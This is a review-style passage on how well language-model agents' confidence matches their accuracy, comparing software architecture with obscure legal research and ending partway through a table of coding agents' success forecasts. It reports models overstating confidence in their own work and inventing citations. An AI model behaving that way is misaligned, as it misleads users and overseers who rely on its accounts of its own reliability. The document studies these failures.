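# Calibration of language-model agents across domains, from software architecture to unfamiliar law

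## What it means for an agent to be calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated if the confidence they report matches how often they are right. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. The idea dates back to at least 1950, when Glenn Brier published what is now called the Brier score in a meteorological journal. Researchers now apply the idea of calibration to language models.

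An agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task over several steps. *Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026) describes a cycle of thinking, acting and observing, in which the model writes out some reasoning, calls a tool such as web search or code execution, and reads the result before reasoning again. Early mistakes can affect later steps. For example, a wrong argument in a database query returns a misleading result that the model then builds on, and there may be no outside signal of the error until the task is over.

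A domain is a field of work with its own tasks and tests of success. An agent's base rate, the share of tasks it gets right, varies from one domain to another. If the base rate is 90% in one domain and 50% in another, a calibrated agent's confidence falls to match, so a person knows to check more of its work in the second.

Software architecture and unfamiliar legal research are useful to compare because they differ so much in how anyone finds out whether the agent was right. Software architecture is the set of decisions about how to divide a system into parts, how the parts communicate and where data is stored. An online shop's engineers, for example, might ask an agent whether to split one large program into separately running services. Competent architects disagree about such questions, and the consequences take years to show. Legal research means finding the statutes, regulations and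 court decisions that govern a question and confirming that they are still in force. It is unfamiliar when the relevant law appears in little of the model's training data, as may be true of a small country's tenancy rules. Such legal questions usually have a right answer that a local lawyer could look up.

Developers publish little that would help with either case. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the reports included calibration results, though all gave results on dozens of benchmarks. They present the review as an illustration rather than a complete survey, but the missing results explain why most of the evidence comes from outside the companies.

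### What the confidence is about

The simplest thing an agent can be confident about is a single answer. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began much of the current work in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by asking whether models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. They named the predicted probability of a correct answer P(IK), for "probability that I know". Sufficiently large models were approximately calibrated on multiple-choice questions under suitable prompting, according to the summary by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Kadavath and colleagues also gave an early warning that later training on human ratings, used to make a model a better assistant, can make its reported confidence less reliable and too high.

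A legal memo may contain twenty claims, each with a citation, and the reader needs to know which ones to look up. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a decision-maker cannot tell from a confidence of 0.7 for a whole response which sentence to trust. A citation can be fabricated, meaning that the authority does not exist, or misgrounded, meaning that the authority exists but does not support the claim. A model could be right that a case exists and wrong about what the court held, so it has to be clear whether a confidence in a citation covers the authority's existence or its support for the claim.

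An agent can also forecast whether it will succeed at a whole task, such as whether its patch will fix the bug or its memo will pass review. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extends P(IK) to P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", which covers an entire run of searches, edits and tests.

Being confident in each part of an answer or task does not justify being equally confident in the whole. If each of twenty claims has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is only 36%. Errors usually aren't independent, so multiplying can give the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of a two-step agent whose steps both depend on one fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 per step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying gives 0.25 for the task. But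 the true chance is 0.5 if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. The step confidences are the same in both cases, so the task's chance of success can't be calculated from them alone.

### How to obtain the number

One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a probability along with its answer, which gives its stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, requesting a letter and a number from 0 to 100 for each. The method works on any model and needs only one query. But the number is itself generated text, so it can repeat patterns found in human writing. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that on one of their tests, models without a built-in reasoning stage gave a multiple of five 91.4%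 of the time, much as people do.

A second route reads the probabilities the model computes while writing. A language model assigns a probability to each token given everything before it, and the product over an answer *y* of *T* tokens to a prompt *x* is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers small products, so researchers often take the *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens, before comparing answers of different lengths. Many commercial providers do not release these probabilities. Token probabilities also measure how likely a wording is, not whether it is true, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability even though they mean the same thing. Reasoning causes another problem, which Michael and colleagues found in their data. Once the model has written "therefore the answer should be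 C", the token C is nearly certain to follow, whether or not C is right. On the three models where they could compare the two, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, which tended to be higher.

Confidence can be estimated without access to the model's internals by running the same question several times and taking the share of runs that give the most common answer. Mao puts the usual number at five to ten samples, with computation rising in proportion. That is tolerable for a trivia question but heavy for an agent, since every sample is a full run with its own tool calls. Someone also has to decide whether runs agree, for example whether two architecture proposals in different words are the same proposal.

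A worse weakness of agreement is that a model can be wrong the same way every time. For example, a model with a firm misconception about an obscure statute would look very consistent. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) compared how well confidence scores separate correct answers from confident errors in which no sample came near the truth. Vote-based scores did no better than chance in any setting tested, while stated confidence still helped somewhat.

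These signals can differ for the same model on the same question, so a calibration result means little unless you know which signal the researchers measured.

### The measures

Every measure below needs two inputs for each case *i*: the agent's confidence *p*, between 0 and 1, and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the agent was right and 0 if not. Hidden tests can supply *y* for programming tasks, but software architecture decisions may have no agreed *y*, and without it these measures can't be calculated.

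An agent is calibrated if, among the cases where it reports confidence *q*, a fraction *q* turn out right, for every value of *q* it uses. The crudest departure from this is overconfidence, the average confidence minus the success rate:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)$$

A negative value means underconfidence. Across eleven models and several question sets, Michael and colleagues found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, which is 9 percentage points of overconfidence. This measure can miss miscalibration because overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others.

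Expected calibration error (ECE) limits the cancelling. One sorts the cases into bins by confidence (0.6 to 0.7, 0.7 to 0.8 and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\bigr|$$

ECE depends on the choice of bins. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten, while Michael and colleagues used ten plus a separate one for absolute certainty. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which method scores best, so small differences in ECE between studies deserve little weight. ECE is also easy to game. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, an agent that always reports its overall accuracy pushes its ECE towards zero without showing which answers are wrong.

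The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and an agent minimises its expected score only by reporting its true probability. An agent that reports 50% confidence on everything scores 0.25. One that guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models in *ConfidenceBench* did worse than that. However, the score combines how far confidence levels are from actual accuracy, how well they separate easy cases from hard ones, and how uncertain the outcomes were.

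Discrimination is the separating part alone. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) writes it with half credit for ties:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

Here *p⁺* is the confidence on a success and *p⁻* is the confidence on a failure. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change it.

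An agent's forecasts can be much too high and still help rank problems by how likely it is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then attack them with search, computation and parallel copies of itself. After an audit, 87 conjectures remained. The mean forecast was 0.617, but the model settled only 9, a rate of 0.103. The ECE was 0.513, almost exactly the gap between the mean forecast and the success rate, because the forecasts were too high in every bin. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than a constant forecast of 0.5 would have scored. A constant forecast of 0.103, available only in hindsight, would have scored about 0.09. The forecasts still had some value for ranking, with an AUROC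 of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 0.75 or more, against 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the forecasts to decide which conjectures to try first, but could not rely on them as probabilities of success. The AUROC is much less certain than the overconfidence because it rests on only nine successes, some of which shared a proof strategy.

### One confidence, two domains

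Suppose an agent reports 70% confidence on each of 200 tasks, 100 in a familiar domain and 100 in an unfamiliar one. It gets 90 of the familiar tasks right and 50 of the unfamiliar ones.

| | Confidence | Success rate | Difference | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar domain | 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar domain | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
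| Pooled | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |

When the domains are pooled, the agent succeeds on 140 of 200 tasks, which matches its reported confidence of 70% and gives an ECE of zero. Within each domain, its confidence is off by 20 points, too low for familiar work and too high for unfamiliar work. Somebody who read only the pooled figure would check too much of the familiar work and too little of the unfamiliar work. The AUROC is 0.5 within each domain and overall because the agent always reports the same confidence, so every comparison between a success and a failure is a tie and earns half credit.

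If the agent instead reports 90% confidence on every answer in the familiar domain and 50% on every answer in the unfamiliar one, with the same outcomes, the ECE is zero in each domain and the pooled Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.17. The pooled AUROC rises to about 0.74, but it is still 0.5 within each domain because the agent still cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. A respectable AUROC on a mixed test may therefore show only that the agent can tell the two subjects apart. That helps in deciding how much to check in each domain, but not in choosing which of fifty legal answers to check.

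In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Pooling results over time can also hide miscalibration. Lin and colleagues tested four models in runs of up to 50 steps and found that averaging over all checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run.

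### Harder tasks or poorer self-knowledge

Harder tasks alone can raise an agent's ECE, so a higher ECE in one domain doesn't necessarily mean that the agent knows itself less well there. For example, an agent that reports 80% confidence on every task has an ECE of 0.05 where it succeeds 75% of the time and 0.40 where it succeeds 40% of the time, even though it assesses itself the same way in both domains.

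Michael and colleagues tested how models' confidence changes with difficulty when the subject stays the same. They gave models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked for the age at death and the probability that this guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the true probabilities from United States life tables. The models' stated probability averaged 34.2% at the one-year margin, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% at the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%. The models were thus overconfident on the hard task and underconfident on the easy one, a pattern which psychologists also find in people and call the hard-easy effect. A simple explanation is that confidence changes too little as difficulty changes.

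GPT-4o, an older model, was also less well calibrated on harder factual questions. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.450 on a hard set of short factual questions, where the model got 35% right, and 0.071 on an easier set, where it got 90% right.

Comparisons of ECE or Brier scores across domains should therefore include each domain's base rate. In the example above, even a perfectly calibrated constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.09 in the familiar domain and 0.25 in the unfamiliar one. A high ECE is still a problem, whatever its cause, because a lawyer who is told that answers are 80% likely to be right is misinformed if only 40% of them are. But the ECE alone is not enough to establish whether the subject's unfamiliarity caused the miscalibration. That requires tasks of similar difficulty in both domains, or at least a comparison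 of discrimination within each.

### What "unfamiliar" can mean

A well-calibrated agent should be less confident about subjects that are rare in its training data, because it has little information to draw on. A subject's familiarity is how well the model's training text covers it. Researchers usually infer familiarity from a proxy, such as the size of a jurisdiction, because few developers let anyone count how often a subject appears in the training data.

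A model's knowledge may also be out of date. A legislature may amend a well-known statute, or a popular software library may change its interface, after the training data was collected. The model may have seen the old version thousands of times, which makes it more confident in an outdated answer, and introspection would not reveal the change. Lin and colleagues group missing and outdated knowledge together as cases for looking things up or handing over. That is sensible for deciding how to act, but testing whether a subject is rare in the training data does not show whether the model's knowledge of it is outdated.

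The subject may also be unfamiliar to the user. A confident error can then do more harm because the user cannot spot it, although the agent's accuracy and calibration are unchanged. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe this of lay readers given wrong drug dosages. A French engineer asking about Delaware company law is in the same position, even though the training data cover that law thoroughly.

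Little-known law can be unfamiliar in all three senses at once. Software architecture is a mixed case because textbooks and blogs discuss the general patterns extensively, while the particular system, with its private code and history of compromises, was probably never in the training data. The user often knows that system better than anyone.

### The missing comparison

A direct comparison of the two cases would test the same agent on software architecture tasks and little-known legal questions under a single protocol, and score its confidence in both. Searches of preprints from mid-2025 onward found no study that did this.

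*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) is the closest study. It tested 20 models on six benchmarks, including LegalBench (legal reasoning) and SciCode (scientific programming), and asked each model to answer yes or no to whether it could solve each item. Once items on which all models agreed were removed, confidence carried almost no information about performance, and a model's self-assessment matched another model's results about as well as its own. This gives reason to suspect that much apparent self-knowledge is general knowledge of which questions are hard. But the study used plain models without tools, its yes-or-no answers cannot show whether a model that is 70% confident is right 70% of the time, and its benchmarks did not cover software architecture or obscure law.

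Two other related papers are less useful. *I-CALM* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini had notably higher Brier scores and ECE on exam questions in law and engineering than in other subjects. Higher is worse on both measures, but the result covers only one small, older model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) covers nine sets of legal and commercial documents and one of code quality, but it calibrates a model's grading against expert scores rather than an agent's confidence in its own work.

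Any claim that agents are better calibrated in software architecture than in unfamiliar law, or the reverse, is an inference across studies that used different models, tasks and criteria for correctness.

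## What theory and question-answering tests say about unfamiliar subjects

There is a good theoretical reason to expect language models to make more mistakes about obscure subjects. It is less clear whether their confidence falls to match. Most of the evidence comes from exam-style questions, which models answer without tools.

### Facts that appear only once

Language models first learn to predict a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model that predicts text well will generate some plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, even if all its training data is true.

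The proof covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a general rule. For example, if a post says that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, a model that never saw the post can't deduce what she ate. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn the rules and apply them to new numbers.

Suppose the training data contain a million posts about lunches, and half of the posts describe a lunch that no other post mentions. If you removed one post at random, there would be a 50% chance that the remaining posts didn't mention its lunch. So about half of new posts from the same source should describe lunches that are missing from the data. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

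A model that imitates the source well will therefore write about half of its own posts about lunches that are missing from its data. It can't tell which of those lunches took place. Far more lunches could have happened than did happen, so nearly all of these posts will be false. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

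Here *n* is the number of training documents, and $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. The third term is tiny when false statements far outnumber true ones. With a million posts, the last term is 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate in at least about 49% of its lunch posts.

The bound assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result but loosens the last assumption, so that an unseen statement's chance of being true can differ from the average by a limited factor. It also concludes that a calibrated model must hallucinate whenever the share of missing facts exceeds the error terms, and that its hallucination rate is then roughly equal to that share.

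For legal research, the bound matters most for obscure law, such as a tribunal decision that appears on only one government website. It matters less for a famous statute, which textbooks, judgments and newspapers all repeat. Kalai and Vempala argue similarly that pretraining creates no statistical need to invent academic references, because paper titles appear in many indexes and CVs. They suggest that limited model capacity may be one reason why models invent them anyway. By the same reasoning, the theorem doesn't explain a fabricated citation to well-known law. It also doesn't give an error rate for most software architecture advice, because whether to split up a program is a matter of judgement, not an arbitrary fact.

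### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that receive a prompt and can answer "I don't know". They imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random false ones. The model accepts a statement if it assigns it more than a certain probability. Writing $\text{err}$ for the share of the model's generated statements that are errors and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of test statements it misclassifies, they show that, in the version without prompts,

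$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration. A model that misclassifies 10% of the test statements will therefore make errors in at least about 20% of what it generates, if the other two terms are small. For birthdays the ratio is about 1 to 364. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

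Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

In the training that follows pretraining, developers could teach models to admit ignorance. But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, so developers who compete on benchmarks have reason to prefer the model that guesses.

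A penalty for errors changes this. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same work, proposes one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know" and a negative score for an error. Suppose the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*) for some threshold *t*. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so answering at 60% confidence earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and the model does better to abstain.

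Neither argument predicts how confident a model will be in a particular domain. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear about that often in real text. Such a model could still report 99% confidence in every statement it made up. Or it could identify those statements as made up when asked, which Kalai and Vempala consider consistent with their theorem. The grading argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but a model that guesses could still report that its answer has only a 10% chance of being right.

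Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI plots showing that GPT-4 was less well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after reinforcement learning than before. People mostly use models that have had such training, so theorems about calibrated pretrained models don't directly apply to those models.

### Confidence as questions get harder

Questions on obscure subjects tend to be hard, so the hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues found is a reason to expect overconfidence on them. Their study is stronger than most because they preregistered their analyses. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all since superseded.

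The effect appeared across subjects as well as within one. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, the models averaged 58.6% accuracy and tended to be overconfident. On science questions and reading passages, where they did very well, every model except the smallest was underconfident. The logic-puzzle result is less reliable because Michael and colleagues kept only questions for which every model gave a usable response, which cut that set from 230 questions to 86. They also discarded 54 answers in which a model hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", which may have made the models look slightly more overconfident than they were.

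*LifeEval*, their age-at-death test, gives a cleaner measure because the researchers could calculate the best possible score on each question. They defined difficulty as one minus that score and estimated the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. Since most models came close to the best possible score, accuracy fell roughly one point for every point of difficulty. A slope of 1 therefore means confidence hardly changed as the questions got harder, and a slope of 0 means it fell as fast as accuracy did.

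| *LifeEval* averages | Five reasoning models | Six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Score (best possible 56.8%) | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Slope of overconfidence on difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, were barely more accurate than the others but much better calibrated. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, meaning its confidence was almost unrelated to difficulty, while DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053. The hard-easy effect therefore varies greatly between language models.

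Reasoning models may well do worse on unfamiliar law than on *LifeEval*, where the difficulty of a question is obvious: guessing an age to within one year is harder than guessing it to within 20. A question about an obscure tenancy rule may look just like one about a famous rule. The model has to detect that it lacks the relevant knowledge, and it may have no information that such a rule exists. Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that the life tables may have been in the models' training data.

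Medical exam questions are closer to this problem because their wording doesn't necessarily show how hard they are. In *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025) gave 48 models 300 questions from a professional self-assessment exam. The exam was behind a paywall, so the questions were less likely to be in the training data. They measured difficulty by the share of human test-takers who answered correctly, and examined its effect in the three best-calibrated models and the three worst. Accuracy fell on harder questions, while confidence stayed about the same.

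Confidence also varied little between models. Llama 3 8B answered 43% of the questions correctly and reported an average confidence of 8.5 out of 10, while OpenAI's o1-preview answered 82% correctly and reported 9.2. o1-preview had an ECE of 0.100, compared with 0.450 for Llama 3 8B, mostly because its accuracy was closer to the high confidence that both models reported. That kind of calibration could easily disappear on subjects where the same model is less accurate.

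These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and few were reasoning models. The exam also had 138 questions that came with images, but the researchers supplied only the text. Some of these questions may have been unanswerable without the images, and a well-calibrated model should have had low confidence on those.

### Ranking answers in specialised subjects

A September 2026 study is more encouraging. In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler tested five models on three question sets they considered increasingly specialised. TruthfulQA covers general subjects on which people often hold misconceptions, MMLU covers academic subjects, and MedMCQA comes from medical entrance exams. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from the exam's options.

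The simplest of the study's nine confidence scores is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. Others come from comparing four answers the model writes, or from the token probabilities of the answer itself. The table gives the best accuracy and the best AUROC among the nine.

| | Accuracy: TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | AUROC: TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
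|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 64% | 45% | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64% | 65% | 44% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62% | 52% | 32% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 51% | 42% | 21% | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 40% | 36% | 22% | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Every model was much less accurate on the medical questions than on the general ones, but its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well on both. Ministral, the smallest model, was roughly half as accurate as GPT-4.1 but ranked its answers better on two of the three sets.

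Kapikiran and colleagues describe this as stable calibration. But AUROC measures only ranking, and they report neither ECE nor average confidence, so their result is compatible with severe overconfidence on the medical questions. Suppose, for example, that an agent answers 100 questions in each of two domains. In both, it reports 80% confidence on half the questions and 60% on the other half.

| | Right at 80% confidence | Right at 60% confidence | Average confidence | Success rate | AUROC |
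|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar domain | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 70% | 70% | 0.62 |
| Unfamiliar domain | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 70% | 30% | 0.62 |

The agent is perfectly calibrated in the familiar domain and overconfident by 40 points in the unfamiliar one, yet it ranks its answers equally well in both. A lawyer who has time to check half of the answers should check the less confident half in either domain. But a lawyer who accepts every answer with at least 75% confidence will be right 80% of the time in the familiar domain and 40% of the time in the unfamiliar one. A confidence threshold tuned on familiar work can't simply be reused on unfamiliar work, even if the ranking is equally good.

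The ranking may not be stable. It uses the best of nine scores for each model and dataset, which a user could identify only with labelled answers. With the simple yes-or-no score, GPT-OSS-120B's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.51 on all three sets, which is about chance. But the lack of a decline doesn't depend on picking the best score each time. A score that combines the yes-or-no question with a "none of the above" option averages an AUROC of 0.63 across the five models on TruthfulQA and 0.67 on each of the other two sets.

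A bigger worry is the use of TruthfulQA as the familiar end of the scale. Its questions target popular misconceptions, so they may prompt confident errors, which make it harder to rank right answers above wrong ones by confidence. An ordinary set of general questions might have given a higher AUROC, and the medical set would then have looked worse by comparison. GPT-OSS-120B also graded all the answers, including its own.

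Familiarity is hard to isolate in any of these studies. Medical entrance exams are probably rarer in training data than general trivia, but they are also harder, and Kapikiran and colleagues did not measure how often the facts appeared in the training data or how hard people found the questions. The reverse of *LifeEval* would vary how often a subject appears in the training data while keeping the questions equally hard. Comparing the EU's data protection regulation with Saudi law, for example, comes closer to that than comparing trivia with medicine.

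### Law compared with medicine

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on law and medicine. Both fields are specialised, so comparing them might show whether legal subjects pose a particular problem. For law, they built 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another, such as by repealing it or extending its validity. For medicine, they used existing licensing-exam questions.

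Each model answered the questions from memory, then with helpful documents, then with documents that the researchers had altered to mislead it. The alterations to legal documents included different dates and exceptions. The prompt allowed the models to disregard material that seemed misleading.

| Accuracy | Law: memory | Helpful documents | Misleading documents | Medicine: memory | Helpful documents | Misleading documents |
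|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |

Molfetta and colleagues call a model's accuracy when given misleading documents "Knowledge Confidence", but they never asked the models for a probability. Their result measures how easily bad sources mislead a model. Such sources can make a legal research agent wrong, but the result does not show whether the agent's confidence would fall.

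The paper concludes that models defer to misleading sources more in law than in medicine, but its figures support this less clearly than the conclusion suggests. When given misleading documents, four of the seven models were less accurate in medicine than in law. Compared with answering from memory, five of the seven lost more accuracy in medicine, and only the two GPT-OSS models lost more in law.

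The large benefit of helpful documents in law is also hard to interpret. Gemini gained 27 points in law and about 3 in medicine, but the researchers wrote the legal questions from the same documents they later supplied, while a language model generated the supporting passages for medicine. This difference in method may explain the gap as much as anything about the two fields does.

Another part of the study bears more directly on whether models recognise when they have no good answer. Molfetta and colleagues took law and medicine questions from MMLU and replaced the correct option with "None of the provided options is correct". Gemini's accuracy fell from 87% to 52% in law and from 92% to 63% in medicine. GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 78% to 46% in law and from 90% to 71% in medicine. Both models often chose a wrong option when they should have rejected them all, and they did so more in law, by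 a small margin for Gemini and a larger one for GPT-OSS-120B.

When they also removed the questions and left only the answer options, Gemini still chose correctly 65% of the time in law and 52% in medicine, far more than the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four options. The wording of the options evidently gives away some answers. High confidence on a legal exam may therefore be justified by clues in the options rather than by knowledge of the law, and it would not be justified without those options.

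A lawyer's request to a research agent doesn't include answer options, and it often doesn't state the legal issue clearly. The agent may also have to search for sources and decide when it has found enough, whereas the models in these tests answered one short question using no sources beyond the prompt. Their confidence scores are useful evidence of how well models can assess their own knowledge, but the tests didn't measure an agent's confidence after an hour of searching.

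### Does training on a subject help?

Medical versions of general models have so far provided little evidence that training a model on an unfamiliar subject reduces its overconfidence. Such training is an obvious remedy if unfamiliarity causes overconfidence. Developers often do it through fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller collection of specialised material.

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. The general model chose the right definition of a medical term in a patient's notes 76.1% of the time and the medical one 74.1%, a difference within the margin of error. In judging whether a term in the notes was jargon that a layperson wouldn't understand, the general model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%. The medical model was also more overconfident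 on both tasks, particularly when its confidence was high.

Of the 368 terms in the second task that only the medical model got wrong, 367 were ordinary words that it had labelled as jargon. Keng and Sun give "tablet" and "addiction" as examples of this error. They found that much the same components contributed to the answers in both models, but the medical model relied more heavily on those that favoured the "jargon" label. When they adjusted the weight of each component, the medical model's accuracy on the task rose to 56.1%. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing tendency to label words as jargon without adding much knowledge about which words are technical.

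This result comes from a single pair of models, and the researchers had no control over how UltraMedical was trained. They tried to train their own version for a fairer comparison but couldn't produce one good enough to use.

In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 1,179 questions about medical images. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, had an average ECE of 0.443 when asked directly for its confidence. Two general models, LLaVA-NeXT and Molmo, did better at 0.327 and 0.277. Du and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on medical examples may damage calibration. But MedVLM-R1, also a medical model, had the lowest ECE, at 0.256.

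MedVLM-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of having it imitate examples, so the training method may matter more than the subject. This is only a guess, because the comparison has just one model of each kind. Du and colleagues also don't report how accurate the models were, so LLaVA-Med's high ECE might reflect a lower success rate. None of the four models could rank its answers well by confidence, with average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56.

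More training on a subject can increase hallucinations. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Kalai and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucinations and then increased them. All this evidence concerns fine-tuning, however, and adding far more text about a subject during pretraining might have a different effect. The theory of once-seen facts implies that repeated exposure should at least remove one cause of errors.

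Training a model on a subject's content differs from directly rewarding it for accurate confidence. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its own country's cases should test the model's calibration again before trusting it, because the model may have learned to write like a local lawyer without learning to recognize when it is wrong about local law.

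## Coding agents that forecast their own success

Coding agents greatly overestimate how often they succeed, even though programming seems like a subject where they could judge their chances well. Manuals, forum answers and public code cover the popular languages thoroughly, and the agent can read the program it is changing. Researchers can score the agent's confidence without asking an expert, because tests hidden from the agent show whether the change works.

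### A hundred repairs

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems that require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, in runs of up to about 15 minutes. A second agent, built on the same model as the one attempting the task, estimated the chance of success. It could read files and search the code and its version history but couldn't run anything.

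Before the work began, the second agent saw only the problem description and the code. During the work, it saw the steps taken so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the set of code changes) twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to look for bugs.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
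| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
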